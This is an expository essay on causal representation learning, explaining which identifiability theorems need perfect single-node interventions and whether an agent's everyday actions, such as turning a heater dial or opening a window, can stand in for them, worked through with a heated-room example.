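# Agent actions and the interventions assumed by identifiability theorems

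## Hidden variables, interventions and actions

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the few quantities that produced raw recordings, such as camera images, and to find out which of those quantities influence which. An image may hold a million pixel values, but a few facts can explain it, such as where the objects are, how bright the lamp is and how far a robot arm has bent. Researchers call these quantities latent variables because they help produce the data but nobody records them. A number of theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm can recover them. Many of these theorems need data from interventions, which are idealized changes that replace the workings of one latent variable and leave everything else alone. People, animals and robots rarely change the world this way. They move several things at once and react to what they see, and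 it isn't clear how far the guarantees still hold for data from such actions.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) set out the field's program. Machine learning and the study of causality had developed separately. Machine learning had become very good at finding patterns in pixels and text, but those patterns often broke when conditions changed. Causal inference had tools for predicting the effects of such changes, but most of it started from variables chosen by a human expert, and an image doesn't come divided into variables. The new field aimed to learn the variables themselves, much as machine learning had earlier stopped relying on people to supply the symbols that a program manipulates.

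### The setup

Take a room with an electric heater. Heater power, Z₁, raises the room temperature, Z₂. A learner has no power meter and no thermometer. It has only pictures from a camera that faces one wall, and every picture depends on both quantities, because the wall's paint changes color with warmth and the glow of the heater lights it up. In symbols,

X = f(Z),

where Z = (Z₁, Z₂) is the pair of latent variables, X is the image and f is the mixing function, the map from the state of the room to the pixels. The learner sees many values of X. It knows neither Z nor f.

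In general there are n latent variables and d recorded numbers, with d usually far larger than n. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) assume that f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so that two different states of the room never give the same picture. Some assumption like this is necessary, because no method can recover a difference that doesn't show in the image. Under this assumption, the image contains all the information about the latent variables, but the learner doesn't know how to recover them from it.

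Identifiability concerns whether the data are enough to settle the answer. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) define a model as identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. They use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is not negative. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no algorithm can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2, however many tosses it is given.

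Latent variables can't be fully identified, because the pictures don't determine which variable comes first or whether heater power is expressed in watts or the logarithm of watts. A different f can compensate for either choice. The usual target is therefore component-wise identifiability, which means that the learner recovers each latent variable separately, up to relabeling and an invertible rescaling of each one. Recovering heater power in unusual units meets this standard, but recovering a mixture of heater power and temperature does not.

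### Why watching is not enough

Suppose first that the two latent variables are independent, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. Rotate by 45 degrees and define

Z₁′ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and Z₂′ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2.

The new variables also have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. Let f′ be the function that undoes the rotation and then applies f, so that f′(Z′) = f(Z) = X for every image. The latent variables Z with mixing function f therefore produce the same images as Z′ with f′, and the learner cannot tell the two apart however much data it sees, even though each variable in Z′ is an equal mix of the two in Z. Statisticians have known this problem for decades from factor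 analysis, where it is called factor rotation.

For linear mixing functions, this rotation problem is specific to Gaussian latent variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues review the proof that independent non-Gaussian latent variables are identifiable in the linear case, up to order and scale. For nonlinear mixing functions, the problem extends to any independent latent variables with smooth densities. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes a construction that stretches each variable separately until its distribution is Gaussian, rotates the result, then reverses the stretching. The new variables have the same joint distribution as the originals but are mixtures of them.

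An older construction, given by Georges Darmois in the early 1950s, is even more permissive. It starts with any two observed quantities, x₁ and x₂, and replaces x₂ with its percentile among all cases with the same x₁. That percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. One can first replace x₁ with any function that mixes the two quantities, so practically anything can serve as one of the "independent components". Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalized the construction in 1999. In *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen summarizes their result as showing that the solution is highly non-unique without temporal structure in the data.

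Machine learning researchers met the problem again when they tried to train neural networks to separate the factors behind images without labels. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) considered any two or more independent latent variables with a density. They proved that infinitely many one-to-one transformations keep the variables' distribution the same while making every new variable depend on every old one, almost everywhere. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-separated models without access to the true factors.

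These results rule out recovering the latent variables from passive data without further assumptions when the mixing function is arbitrary and the samples are independent of one another. Hyvärinen and colleagues list several conditions that can make recovery possible: latent variables with enough structure over time, an extra recorded variable that shifts their distributions, or restrictions on f. Locatello and colleagues likewise stress that real data may have structure that a method can exploit.

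Heater power and temperature are dependent, which makes things worse. If both are measured as deviations from their averages, in suitable units, we can model power as Z₁ = U₁ and temperature as Z₂ = U₁ + U₂, where U₂ stands for everything else that warms or cools the room, such as the weather, and U₁ and U₂ are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Power then has variance 1, temperature has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses the same distribution in an example. A learner that looks for independent sources may well return U₁ and U₂, the heater and the weather, with no variable for temperature. Or it may return a rotation of them. After a 45-degree rotation, the first new source is (U₁ + U₂)/√2, which is the temperature on another scale. Heater power then equals half the temperature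 plus independent noise of variance 1/2, so in this model the room's temperature drives the heater. This is physically absurd, but it fits the data perfectly, and it would fit just as well if the learner had a thermometer and a power meter.

### Mechanisms and interventions

The two accounts disagree about what would happen if somebody interfered. To put that into mathematics one needs a model that covers interference as well as observation, and the standard one is the causal Bayesian network. It has two parts. The first is a graph without cycles, whose arrows run from direct causes, called parents, to their effects. The second is a conditional distribution for each variable given its parents, and that distribution is the variable's mechanism. Multiplied together, the mechanisms give the joint distribution:

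p(z) = ∏ᵢ pᵢ(zᵢ | paᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. For the room this is p(z₁, z₂) = p₁(z₁) p₂(z₂ | z₁).

We can also write the same joint distribution the other way round, as the distribution of temperature times that of power given temperature. The product therefore has causal content only if we assume that one factor can change while the others stay the same. Schölkopf and colleagues call this the principle of independent causal mechanisms. They also hypothesize, importantly for learning, that small changes in the world usually affect only a few mechanisms, even when they alter nearly every pixel.

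An intervention is an operation on the model that replaces some of the factors. If J is the set of variables whose mechanisms it replaces, the new distribution is

p̃(z) = ∏ᵢ∉ᴊ pᵢ(zᵢ | paᵢ) × ∏ⱼ∈ᴊ qⱼ(zⱼ | paⱼ),

with new mechanisms qⱼ for the targets and the old pᵢ for everything else. An intervention with one target is a single-node intervention, and one with several targets is a multi-node intervention.

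Now suppose a powerful air-conditioning unit holds the room at a set temperature whatever the heater does. The factor p₂(z₂ | z₁) is replaced by some q₂(z₂) that does not depend on heater power, and the joint distribution becomes p₁(z₁) q₂(z₂). This is a perfect, or hard, intervention on Z₂, meaning that the target no longer depends on its causes. Schölkopf and colleagues reserve the word "hard" for setting a variable to a constant, while von Kügelgen and colleagues let the new value be random as long as the parents have no influence on it. The theorems require only the wider sense.

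Clamping can also rule out the backwards account, in which the temperature drives the heater. If the temperature is held 2 units above average and the heater drives the temperature, heater power keeps its old distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the temperature drove the heater, power would shift to mean 1 and variance 1/2. When both quantities are measured directly, this one experiment settles the direction. It doesn't when only camera images are available, because the unknown mixing function adds further ambiguities. The theorems therefore require more than this one experiment. Von Kügelgen and colleagues, for instance, use two different perfect interventions on every latent variable.

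Opening a window is a soft intervention, also called an imperfect intervention. It changes the mechanism that sets the temperature, but the temperature still depends on heater power. The room gets colder and each extra unit of heater power warms it less, so the temperature might now follow Z₂ = ½Z₁ − 2 + U₂. The joint distribution is now p₁(z₁) q₂(z₂ | z₁).

Then someone drags the heater to the window and knocks the power dial on the way. Heater power now has a new distribution, and the heater loses some of its warmth through the glass, so the same power warms the room less. Both factors change, to q₁(z₁) q₂(z₂ | z₁), which makes this a multi-node intervention. It is also soft, since temperature still depends on power. (Heater power has no causes in this small model, so any new mechanism for it is perfect by default.) The move might also change how the glow falls on the wall, which would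 alter f itself. Von Kügelgen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that all environments, meaning datasets each gathered under one fixed condition, share the same mixing function.

### From interventions to actions

Agents looked like the obvious source of interventional data. Schölkopf and colleagues begin their paper by observing that machine learning often discards information that animals use heavily, including their own interventions in the world. They regard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its actions, as closer to causality than most machine learning because it sometimes estimates the effects of actions directly. Others have built on the idea. *Causal Triplet* (2023), a benchmark for causal representation learning, takes the viewpoint of an embodied agent that discovers causal models by acting. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations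 to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes BISCUIT, a method that treats an agent's influence on each causal variable as an unknown on-off switch.

Kulkarni, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *ROPES*, take the joint angles of a robot arm as Z and images of the arm as X, and argue that commanding the joints naturally produces interventions. In their simulated experiments, they changed the distribution of one joint angle at a time, and the learner recovered angles that correlated strongly with the true ones without any labeled poses. However, the arm moved only to generate data. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that when an arm performs a task, its joints are coupled, so a change in one angle forces changes in others. A robot performing a task therefore does not generally provide clean single-joint interventions.

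A more basic difficulty than coupled joints is that an intervention is a step in a calculation, replacing one factor with another, while an action is a physical event. Jørgensen and colleagues keep the two strictly apart and show that a causal model predicts nothing about actions until someone has specified which actions correspond to which interventions, which is itself disputed. In *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, Cohen (2022) had made a similar criticism from a robotics perspective, that existing frameworks do not indicate which behavior policies (the rules by which an agent picks its actions) should count as interventions. Treating each low-level motor command as an intervention doesn't help much, because a pulse of current to the left wheel of a robot that is pushing the heater corresponds to no obvious change in p₁ or p₂.

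Some actions don't change the mechanisms. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) separates actions that change the process under study from actions that change only where, when or how somebody measures it. Turning the camera, for example, gives the learner new pictures but doesn't change the heater or the temperature. Other actions depend on the variable they change, as when an agent opens the window whenever the room gets hot. Schölkopf and colleagues warned that a policy that depends on other variables may not be a hard intervention.

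A theorem about interventions on Z₁ and Z₂ therefore applies to a learner in the room only to the extent that the actions there behave like the interventions in the proof. How closely they must match depends on what the learner is trying to recover. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue that many proofs that recover latent variables rely on something that stays the same across data sets, and that this invariance need not come from a causal intervention. Recovering the graph often requires explicit causal assumptions as well, such as interventions. An action that doesn't meet the definition of an intervention may still leave enough unchanged for a learner to recover the heater and the temperature, but not the arrow between them.

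## What the theorems assume and why the proofs need it

Whether an action can stand in for an intervention depends on how the proof uses the intervention. The proof that von Kügelgen and colleagues give for two latent variables is a good example because it is short enough to follow and their theorem puts very few restrictions on the mechanisms or the mixing function.

### One theorem in full

The learner has three sets of images. Nobody interferes while the camera records the first set, which I'll call the undisturbed data in what follows. For each of the other two, somebody makes a perfect intervention on one latent variable, a different variable each time. The learner knows which set is undisturbed, but not which variable changed in which of the others. The theorem also assumes that:

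- The mixing function f is smooth, has a smooth inverse and is the same in all three sets.
- All densities are smooth and positive everywhere, so no combination of values is impossible.
- The latent variables have no independences beyond those that the graph implies. This condition is known as faithfulness.
- Each intervention makes a difference everywhere, in the sense that the ratio of the new mechanism to the old one, qᵢ(zᵢ)/pᵢ(zᵢ | paᵢ), never has zero slope in zᵢ.
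- The old and new mechanisms are not fine-tuned to each other. If Z₁ is the cause and Z₂ the effect, there is some continuous function φ for which the average of φ(q₂(Z₂)/p₂(Z₂ | Z₁)) in the undisturbed data differs from its average in the data with the intervention on Z₁. This is the genericity condition.

Now take any rival model that satisfies the same assumptions and reproduces all three sets of images exactly. Call its latent variables Y₁ and Y₂. The theorem guarantees a relabeling π and smooth invertible functions gᵢ such that

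Y_π(i) = gᵢ(Zᵢ) for each i,

and the rival graph has an arrow from Y_π(i) to Y_π(j) exactly when the true graph has one from Zᵢ to Zⱼ. This is component-wise identifiability plus the graph. In the room, the learner ends up with two numbers for each image, one a function of heater power alone and the other a function of temperature alone, and with the arrow between them.

More interventions wouldn't narrow this down. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that, in any model in the class, intervening on the same number of variables can reproduce the effect of a new intervention. The units therefore stay unknown, and the learner can't predict the exact outcome of an intervention in degrees or watts. But the strength of one variable's influence on another is the same in all the equivalent models, if measured by how much removing the arrow between the two variables changes the joint distribution.

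### The proof in the heated room

As before, heater power is Z₁ ~ N(0, 1) and temperature is Z₂ = Z₁ + U₂, where U₂ ~ N(0, 1) is independent of Z₁. In the dial data, somebody turns up the power, so Z₁ ~ N(1, 1). In the clamp data, the air conditioner holds the temperature close to 2 whatever the heater power is, so Z₂ ~ N(2, ¼).

Pick an image and compare its density in the dial data with its density in the undisturbed data. The image comes from exactly one state of the room, (z₁, z₂). Its density is the density of that state times a factor for how much f stretches or squeezes space there. Since f is the same in both sets, this factor cancels. So does p₂(z₂ | z₁), because turning the dial doesn't change how the room responds to heat. What remains is

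(density in dial data) / (density in undisturbed data) = q₁(z₁)/p₁(z₁) = exp(z₁ − ½).

Temperature no longer appears in the equation. The learner can calculate the left-hand side from images alone, and that side depends only on heater power and rises with it. So the learner can recover heater power, in unknown units.

Temperature is harder. Dividing the clamp density by the undisturbed density leaves q₂(z₂)/p₂(z₂ | z₁), which still contains heater power. So consider rivals that get heater power right and temperature wrong:

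Y₁ = Z₁ and Y₂ = Z₂ + cZ₁, for some constant c.

In the undisturbed data, the covariance of Y₁ and Y₂ is 1 + c. When c = −1, the covariance is zero and Y₂ equals U₂, the weather. This is the previous section's model without a temperature variable, which has no arrow and fits both the undisturbed data and the dial data perfectly.

The clamp data rule it out. Clamping makes Z₂ independent of Z₁, so

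Cov(Z₁, Z₂ + cZ₁) = Cov(Z₁, Z₂) + c Var(Z₁) = 0 + c = c.

In the rival model, the clamp has to be a perfect intervention on Y₂, which requires Y₂ to be independent of Y₁ in the clamp data. They are independent only if c = 0, which makes Y₂ the true temperature. In the weather model, where c = −1, they are far from independent, with a correlation of about −0.89 in the clamp data.

Rivals need not be linear. In general, the true temperature is some function Z₂ = ψ(Y₁, Y₂), where Y₁ is heater power in some units. In the clamp data, neither Y₂ nor Z₂ depends on heater power. Therefore, at every level of power, ψ must turn the same distribution of Y₂ into the same distribution of Z₂. Only two smooth invertible functions on the line can do this, one increasing and one decreasing, and ψ can't jump from one to the other as power varies smoothly. So ψ doesn't depend on Y₁, and Y₂ is temperature in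 other units. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that this step fails for soft interventions in general, because the distributions of Y₂ and Z₂ could then vary with heater power.

The last step is to find the arrow between power and temperature. The two are dependent in the undisturbed data, so there must be one. Now that the learner has both quantities, the clamp determines the arrow's direction just as it would if the learner had a power meter and a thermometer.

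So far the rival model has matched each intervention to the right variable. But the learner doesn't know which variable was intervened on in each dataset, so a rival could swap them, attributing the dial data to an intervention on its effect, Y₂, and the clamp data to one on its cause, Y₁. The ratio that isolated heater power then doesn't help, because the equations now link a function of Y₁ alone to R = q₂(Z₂)/p₂(Z₂ | Z₁), which involves both true variables. If the dial data came from an intervention on Y₂, then Y₁ would have the same distribution there as in the undisturbed data, and so would R, which is a function of Y₁ in the rival model. The genericity condition rules out this swap by requiring that R have different distributions in the two datasets.

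We can check this condition by hand in the room example. Suppose the dial raises average power to m and the clamp holds the temperature around μ. If φ is the logarithm, the two averages differ unless μ² = (m − μ)², which means m = 0 (nobody touched the dial) or m = 2μ. With m = 1, the condition fails only if the clamp is centered exactly on ½, and ours is centered on 2. Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard the condition as mild because violating it would take an odd coincidence like this.

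Strictly speaking, the heated room violates the condition on slopes, because for the clamp the slope of q₂(z₂)/p₂(z₂ | z₁) is zero wherever z₁ + 3z₂ = 8. Any linear Gaussian pair with an arrow between them has a line where this slope is zero. *Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić and colleagues, 2023) requires a nonzero slope only almost everywhere. The room satisfies this weaker condition, which is called interventional discrepancy.

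### More than two variables

With n latent variables, there are n! − 1 ways to match the interventions to the wrong variables, which is 119 for five variables and about 3.6 million for ten. Each wrong matching would need its own version of the genericity condition. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one perfect intervention per variable is still enough, but their proof uses two.

Their theorem for any n uses pairs of datasets from perfect interventions on the same variable. The two interventions in a pair give that variable different new distributions, such as one clamp around 2 and another around −1. The learner knows which datasets form a pair but not which variable was intervened on. Dividing one dataset's density by the other's cancels everything except qᵢ(zᵢ)/qᵢ′(zᵢ), where qᵢ and qᵢ′ are the two new distributions. No other variable appears in this ratio because both interventions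 cut the target from its causes. Temperature can now be recovered as easily as heater power was, and the proof needs neither undisturbed data nor the genericity condition.

Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, prove that two perfect interventions per variable suffice even if the learner doesn't know which datasets intervene on the same variable, provided that undisturbed data are also available. With such data, they also do not need to assume faithfulness, which they describe as hard to verify. Their method uses the score, the gradient of the log density. Between two perfect interventions on the same variable, the score of the true latent variables changes in only one coordinate. No wrong candidate for the inverse of f can produce fewer changes in total, so the algorithm searches for the candidate that produces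 the fewest, trying every possible pairing if the pairs are unknown.

These results assume exact densities, and recovery can be much worse with estimated ones. Varıcı and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated systems with known pairs. With five latent variables, five recorded numbers and exact scores, the average relative error in the latent variables was 0.03, and the recovered graph differed from the true one by 0.12 edges. With scores estimated from data, the error rose to 1.19, which is worse than guessing zero every time, and the graph was wrong by 5.1 edges, when the true graphs had about five edges on average.

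Is the second intervention really necessary? Several theorems manage with one by assuming more about something else:

- Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, assume that both the mechanisms and the mixing function are linear.
- Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2023), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*, keep the mixing linear but use mechanisms that are sufficiently nonlinear.
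- *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) allows general mixing but requires linear Gaussian latent variables. This covers the heated room.
- Liang and colleagues restrict neither the mixing nor the mechanisms to a particular form, but their learner already knows the graph and the target of every intervention.

So the proofs need the second intervention because the graph and the targets are unknown, and f and the mechanisms can take almost any form. If the conjecture is right, fewer interventions would be enough even in this setting.

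### The assumptions, one by one

The table lists the assumptions that an agent is most likely to break, with the step of the argument that uses each one.

| Assumption | Step that uses it | Everyday action that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Data sorted by intervention | The proof compares the density of an image in one dataset with its density in another. | Someone fiddles with the dial and the air conditioner all day while the camera saves everything to one unlabeled file. |
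| One target | Every mechanism except the target's cancels in the ratio, which isolates heater power. | Someone drags the heater to the window and knocks the dial on the way. |
| Target cut from its causes | Under the clamp, Z₂ + cZ₁ stays dependent on Z₁ unless c = 0. | Someone opens the window. |
| Every latent variable targeted | Each variable needs data that rule out its own rivals. Without the clamp, Z₂ − Z₁ fits as well as Z₂. | A tenant only ever turns the dial. |
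| Same f throughout | The stretching factor cancels in the ratio. | Someone moves the camera to another shelf. |
| No unmodeled common cause | The distribution of temperature given power is the same with and without the intervention on power, so it cancels. | A tenant turns up the heater in cold weather, which also cools the room. |
| Independent samples | The images in each dataset determine one fixed density. | Someone switches on the heater and films the room as it warms up. |

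The common cause is the least obvious of these. In the undisturbed data, high power coincides with cold weather because the tenant turns the heater up when it is cold. If an experimenter sets the dial at random, high power is equally likely on warm and cold days. The average temperature at a given power setting therefore differs between the two datasets, even though the heater warms the room as before. As a result, the factor that should cancel does not, and the ratio no longer isolates heater power.

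### Which assumptions other proofs can drop

Some of these assumptions are essential to the whole approach, while others belong to one way of proving the result. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, help to separate them. They show that the linear Gaussian, nonparametric and score-based theorems all rest on the same quantity, the log ratio of the latent densities in two environments. For an intervention with target set J, it equals

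Σⱼ∈ᴊ [log qⱼ(zⱼ | paⱼ) − log pⱼ(zⱼ | paⱼ)].

The mechanisms outside J have canceled. The proof of each theorem then shows, by its own argument, that only relabeling and rescaling leave all these ratios unchanged.

Without separate datasets, there is no ratio to take. If we pool the undisturbed, dial and clamp images into one unlabeled file, they form a single distribution, and the impossibility results for passive data apply again. A similar problem arises if f can change arbitrarily between datasets, because each dataset is then a separate passive problem. I therefore think sorted data and a shared f are essential to this family of proofs, though not to methods that rely instead on structure over time or a restricted f.

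The need to intervene on every latent variable is also hard to avoid. Squires and colleagues give an example with two latent variables, a cause and its effect, in which the only intervention cuts the variance of the cause from 1 to ¼. The two recorded quantities have variances 20 and 13 and covariance −16 before the intervention, and 8, 6.25 and −7 after it. A model whose latent variables are independent gives the same numbers, so the learner can't tell whether one latent variable affects the other. This is a worst-case result, though. When the only intervention is on the effect, the learner can find the target and the arrow, although preliminary calculations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the remaining parameters stay undetermined. Liang and colleagues prove that, with single-node interventions, even a learner who knows the graph needs as many interventional datasets as there are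 latent variables.

Identifiability can fail when an intervention targets a variable but barely changes it. Liang and colleagues construct two independent latent variables whose densities are flat over the same square before and after each intervention. One can rotate the points inside the square around its center, by an angle that depends on each point's distance from the center, without changing any of the distributions. The rotated variables are mixtures of the true ones, but no amount of data would distinguish the two sets. Some version of the slope condition is therefore necessary.

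Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, acknowledge that targeting every variable is demanding. For example, it may be impossible to intervene on the rainfall in a region. They also object that anyone who can intervene on every latent variable already knows something about variables that are supposed to be entirely unknown.

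The requirement of one target per intervention is different because it depends on the proof technique. Squires and colleagues use the change an intervention makes to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the recorded data. If the target has no causes, the change has rank one, so a single direction in the data accounts for all of it. The algorithm finds such variables first and then works down the graph. With several targets at once, the change no longer has rank one. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) instead combine environments to recover linear models from perfect interventions on several unknown targets at once.

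Hardly anyone defends the single-target assumption as realistic. Zhang and colleagues call their own use of it "overly optimistic" for many applications, since drugs often hit several targets. Squires and colleagues suggest small molecules acting on a cell as a possible application, but they don't expect all of the molecules to be selective and propose filtering out those that aren't. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) argues that the field can't fulfill its promise without dropping the assumption.

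Other conditions are needed in one proof but not in another. If a thermostat holds the room at exactly 21 degrees, temperature has no density, so the argument of von Kügelgen and colleagues doesn't apply. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of intervention. Its proof relies on which combinations of values can occur and assumes nothing about how likely each one is, but it does require the mixing function to be polynomial.

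An invertible f isn't always necessary either. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) treats linear systems that can have more latent variables than observed ones. One perfect intervention per latent variable still determines the graph and the coefficients, provided the noise is not Gaussian. But the learner can't recover the latent values behind a particular observation, because many latent states produce the same observation.

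An unmodeled common cause can be modeled by adding it to the latent variables, but von Kügelgen and colleagues note that this can lead to very large systems, in which an invertible f is less plausible. In the room example, the weather would have to be visible in every picture of the wall, and their theorem would also require someone to intervene on it.

Liang and colleagues define their data as independent samples, but the proofs use only the resulting density, so independence matters less than the definition suggests. A long enough recording of a room in a steady state gives the same density as independent samples would, even though neighboring frames look alike. Filming a room as it warms up is a problem because the density keeps changing.

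The remaining assumption is that an intervention cuts the target off from its causes, but recovering the graph doesn't always require this. With linear mixing and sufficiently nonlinear mechanisms, Varici and colleagues recover the whole graph from soft interventions. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) also recovers the graph, from environments that need not be single-node perfect interventions, if each latent variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. In both cases, though, a recovered variable may be mixed with its "surrounding" parents, the ones that directly cause both the variable and everything it directly causes. Heater power is such a parent of temperature. The mechanisms in the heated room are linear, so the result of Varici and colleagues doesn't cover it. In a room that met the conditions of either theorem,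 the learner would recover the arrow from heater power to temperature, but the variable it recovered for temperature could be a mixture of the two.

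## Actions that alter a mechanism without cutting it

Most things people do to change a room's temperature are soft interventions. Opening a window, drawing the curtains or hanging a rug on a cold wall doesn't stop the heater from warming the room. The proof for two latent variables relied on an air conditioner that held the temperature steady whatever the heater did. Without an action like that, the learner can't distinguish temperature from a mixture of temperature and heater power.

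### A window instead of the clamp

Keep the undisturbed data and the dial data, but replace the clamp data with images of the room with the window open, where Z₂ = ½Z₁ − 2 + U₂. Now consider a rival model that gets heater power right and replaces temperature with

Z₂′ = Z₂ + cZ₁, for some constant c.

The rival produces the same images if its mixing function is f′(z₁, z₂′) = f(z₁, z₂′ − cz₁), which subtracts the extra heater power and then applies f. This function is smooth, has a smooth inverse and is the same in every dataset, just as f is. At a fixed level of heater power, moving from Z₂ to Z₂′ only slides the scale by cz₁, so the rival's mechanism for its second variable is

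p₂′(z₂′ | z₁) = p₂(z₂′ − cz₁ | z₁).

The same formula turns q₂ into q₂′, so the rival's mechanism changes exactly when the true one does, and the distribution of Z₁ stays the same.

| Data | Heater power in both models | True temperature | Rival's second variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | N(0, 1) | Z₂ = Z₁ + U₂ | Z₂′ = (1 + c)Z₁ + U₂ |
| Dial | N(1, 1) | Z₂ = Z₁ + U₂ | Z₂′ = (1 + c)Z₁ + U₂ |
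| Window | N(0, 1) | Z₂ = ½Z₁ − 2 + U₂ | Z₂′ = (½ + c)Z₁ − 2 + U₂ |

In both models the dial changes only the first mechanism and the window changes only the second. Every value of c fits all three datasets perfectly. Opening more windows doesn't help, because the substitution works for any q₂. Zhang and colleagues remark that with general soft interventions one can always add the cause to the effect and still have a valid explanation. The mixture can also be any smooth nonlinear function of Z₁ and Z₂ that keeps rising with Z₂ and takes every value at each level of power.

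The rival model also fits the clamp data if the learner allows soft interventions. In that model, the air conditioner gives Z₂′ the mechanism 2 + cZ₁ plus noise. The earlier proof excluded this model by requiring the clamp to be a perfect intervention in every candidate model. So cutting the heater's influence does not help the agent unless the learner also knows that the agent has cut it.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, raise the natural objection that soft interventions can approximate hard ones as closely as one likes, so a small remaining influence shouldn't matter much. It matters a great deal to a learner that allows soft interventions, because every c still fits however weak the influence is. In this linear example, though, a small remaining influence causes only a small error if the learner wrongly assumes a complete cut.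 Such a learner picks the c that makes Z₂′ independent of heater power in the window data. For our window that is c = −½, so the learner reports temperature minus half the heater power. If the open window left only a tenth of the heater's influence, the learner would choose c = −0.1 and come close to the truth.

### Why effects mix with their causes

The opposite mixture, Y₁ = Z₁ + cZ₂, generally doesn't fit. If Y₁ is the cause in a rival model, only an intervention on Y₁ can change its distribution. Its mean is 0 in the undisturbed data, 1 + c in the dial data and −2c in the window data. Unless c is 0 or −1, both interventions change the mean, so both would have to target Y₁ and neither would target the other variable.

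The general reason for the asymmetry is that the log density ratio from the previous section involves the target of an intervention and the target's causes, but not its effects. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) builds its algorithm on this fact. The estimate of a variable can therefore be contaminated by that variable's causes, but not by its effects.

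The exception is c = −1, where the rival fails. Here Y₁ = Z₁ − Z₂, which is the weather, U₂, with its sign reversed. The dial doesn't affect the weather, so in the rival, the window has to be the intervention on the weather. But in the window data Y₁ equals ½Z₁ + 2 − U₂, which depends on heater power, although the two were independent before. Whatever second variable the rival uses, that variable's mechanism would also have to change, but the window was supposed to have only one target.

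Suppose instead that the window lowers the temperature by 2 at every heater setting, so that Z₂ = Z₁ − 2 + U₂. This is a shift intervention, which moves the target and leaves its response to its causes unchanged. The rival model now fits, with the weather driving the temperature, the window changing the weather, and the dial acting as a soft intervention on temperature. This model omits heater power and places the window's target upstream of the dial's instead of downstream. Zhang and colleagues give this example with almost the same numbers. The earlier model, which has only heater power and weather with no arrow between them, also fits. von Kügelgen and colleagues had such models in mind when they required perfect interventions, because if an intervention only replaces the noise in a mechanism, the spurious solution with independent variables should look just like the truth.

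How a soft intervention changes the mechanism determines what the learner can recover. If the window changes how strongly the heater warms the room, the learner cannot recover the exact temperature but can still recover the arrow. If the window only makes the room colder, the learner may not be able to recover the arrow either.

### What the theorems recover

Zhang and colleagues avoid the reversal with a condition called linear interventional faithfulness. Roughly, if an action changes a variable, no linear combination of one of that variable's nearest effects with variables that are not its effects may stay unchanged. The heated room violates this condition because turning the dial leaves Z₂ − Z₁ unchanged. A room in which temperature depended on the square of heater power would satisfy it if the dial changed the variance of the power.

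If the mixing function is a polynomial that meets a rank condition, passive data determine the latent variables up to an unknown linear transformation. Given one intervention per variable, the learner then looks for a linear combination whose distribution changes under only one intervention. The condition guarantees that such a combination is a variable without causes. The learner sets that variable aside and repeats the search among the rest. This gives the ancestral order, which specifies for every pair of variables whether one is upstream of the other.

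The ancestral order doesn't distinguish direct influences from indirect ones. For example, a chair beside the heater might take up heat both from the air and directly from the glow, so that its temperature depends on Z₁ + Z₂. If the learner's version of air temperature is Z₁ + Z₂, the chair depends on that variable alone, and the direct arrow from heater to chair disappears. Zhang and colleagues construct a case like this that meets their first condition. They recover the whole graph by adding a second condition, that no such remixing creates an independence that hides an arrow. Under mild assumptions, the second condition follows from the first if the graph has at most one path between any two variables.

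With linear mixing, nonlinear mechanisms can serve the same purpose. Linear ones usually fail, as Varici and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper, because their slopes are the same everywhere. The data before and after an intervention therefore give only two sets of slopes, and for a variable with two or more causes, two sets are too few to rule out every combination that hides the intervention. Slopes vary enough in quadratic mechanisms of full rank and in two-layer neural networks that meet a similar rank condition. With a single cause, a change of slope is sufficient even for a linear mechanism. This is why our window, which cuts the slope from 1 to ½, preserves the arrow while a pure shift does not.

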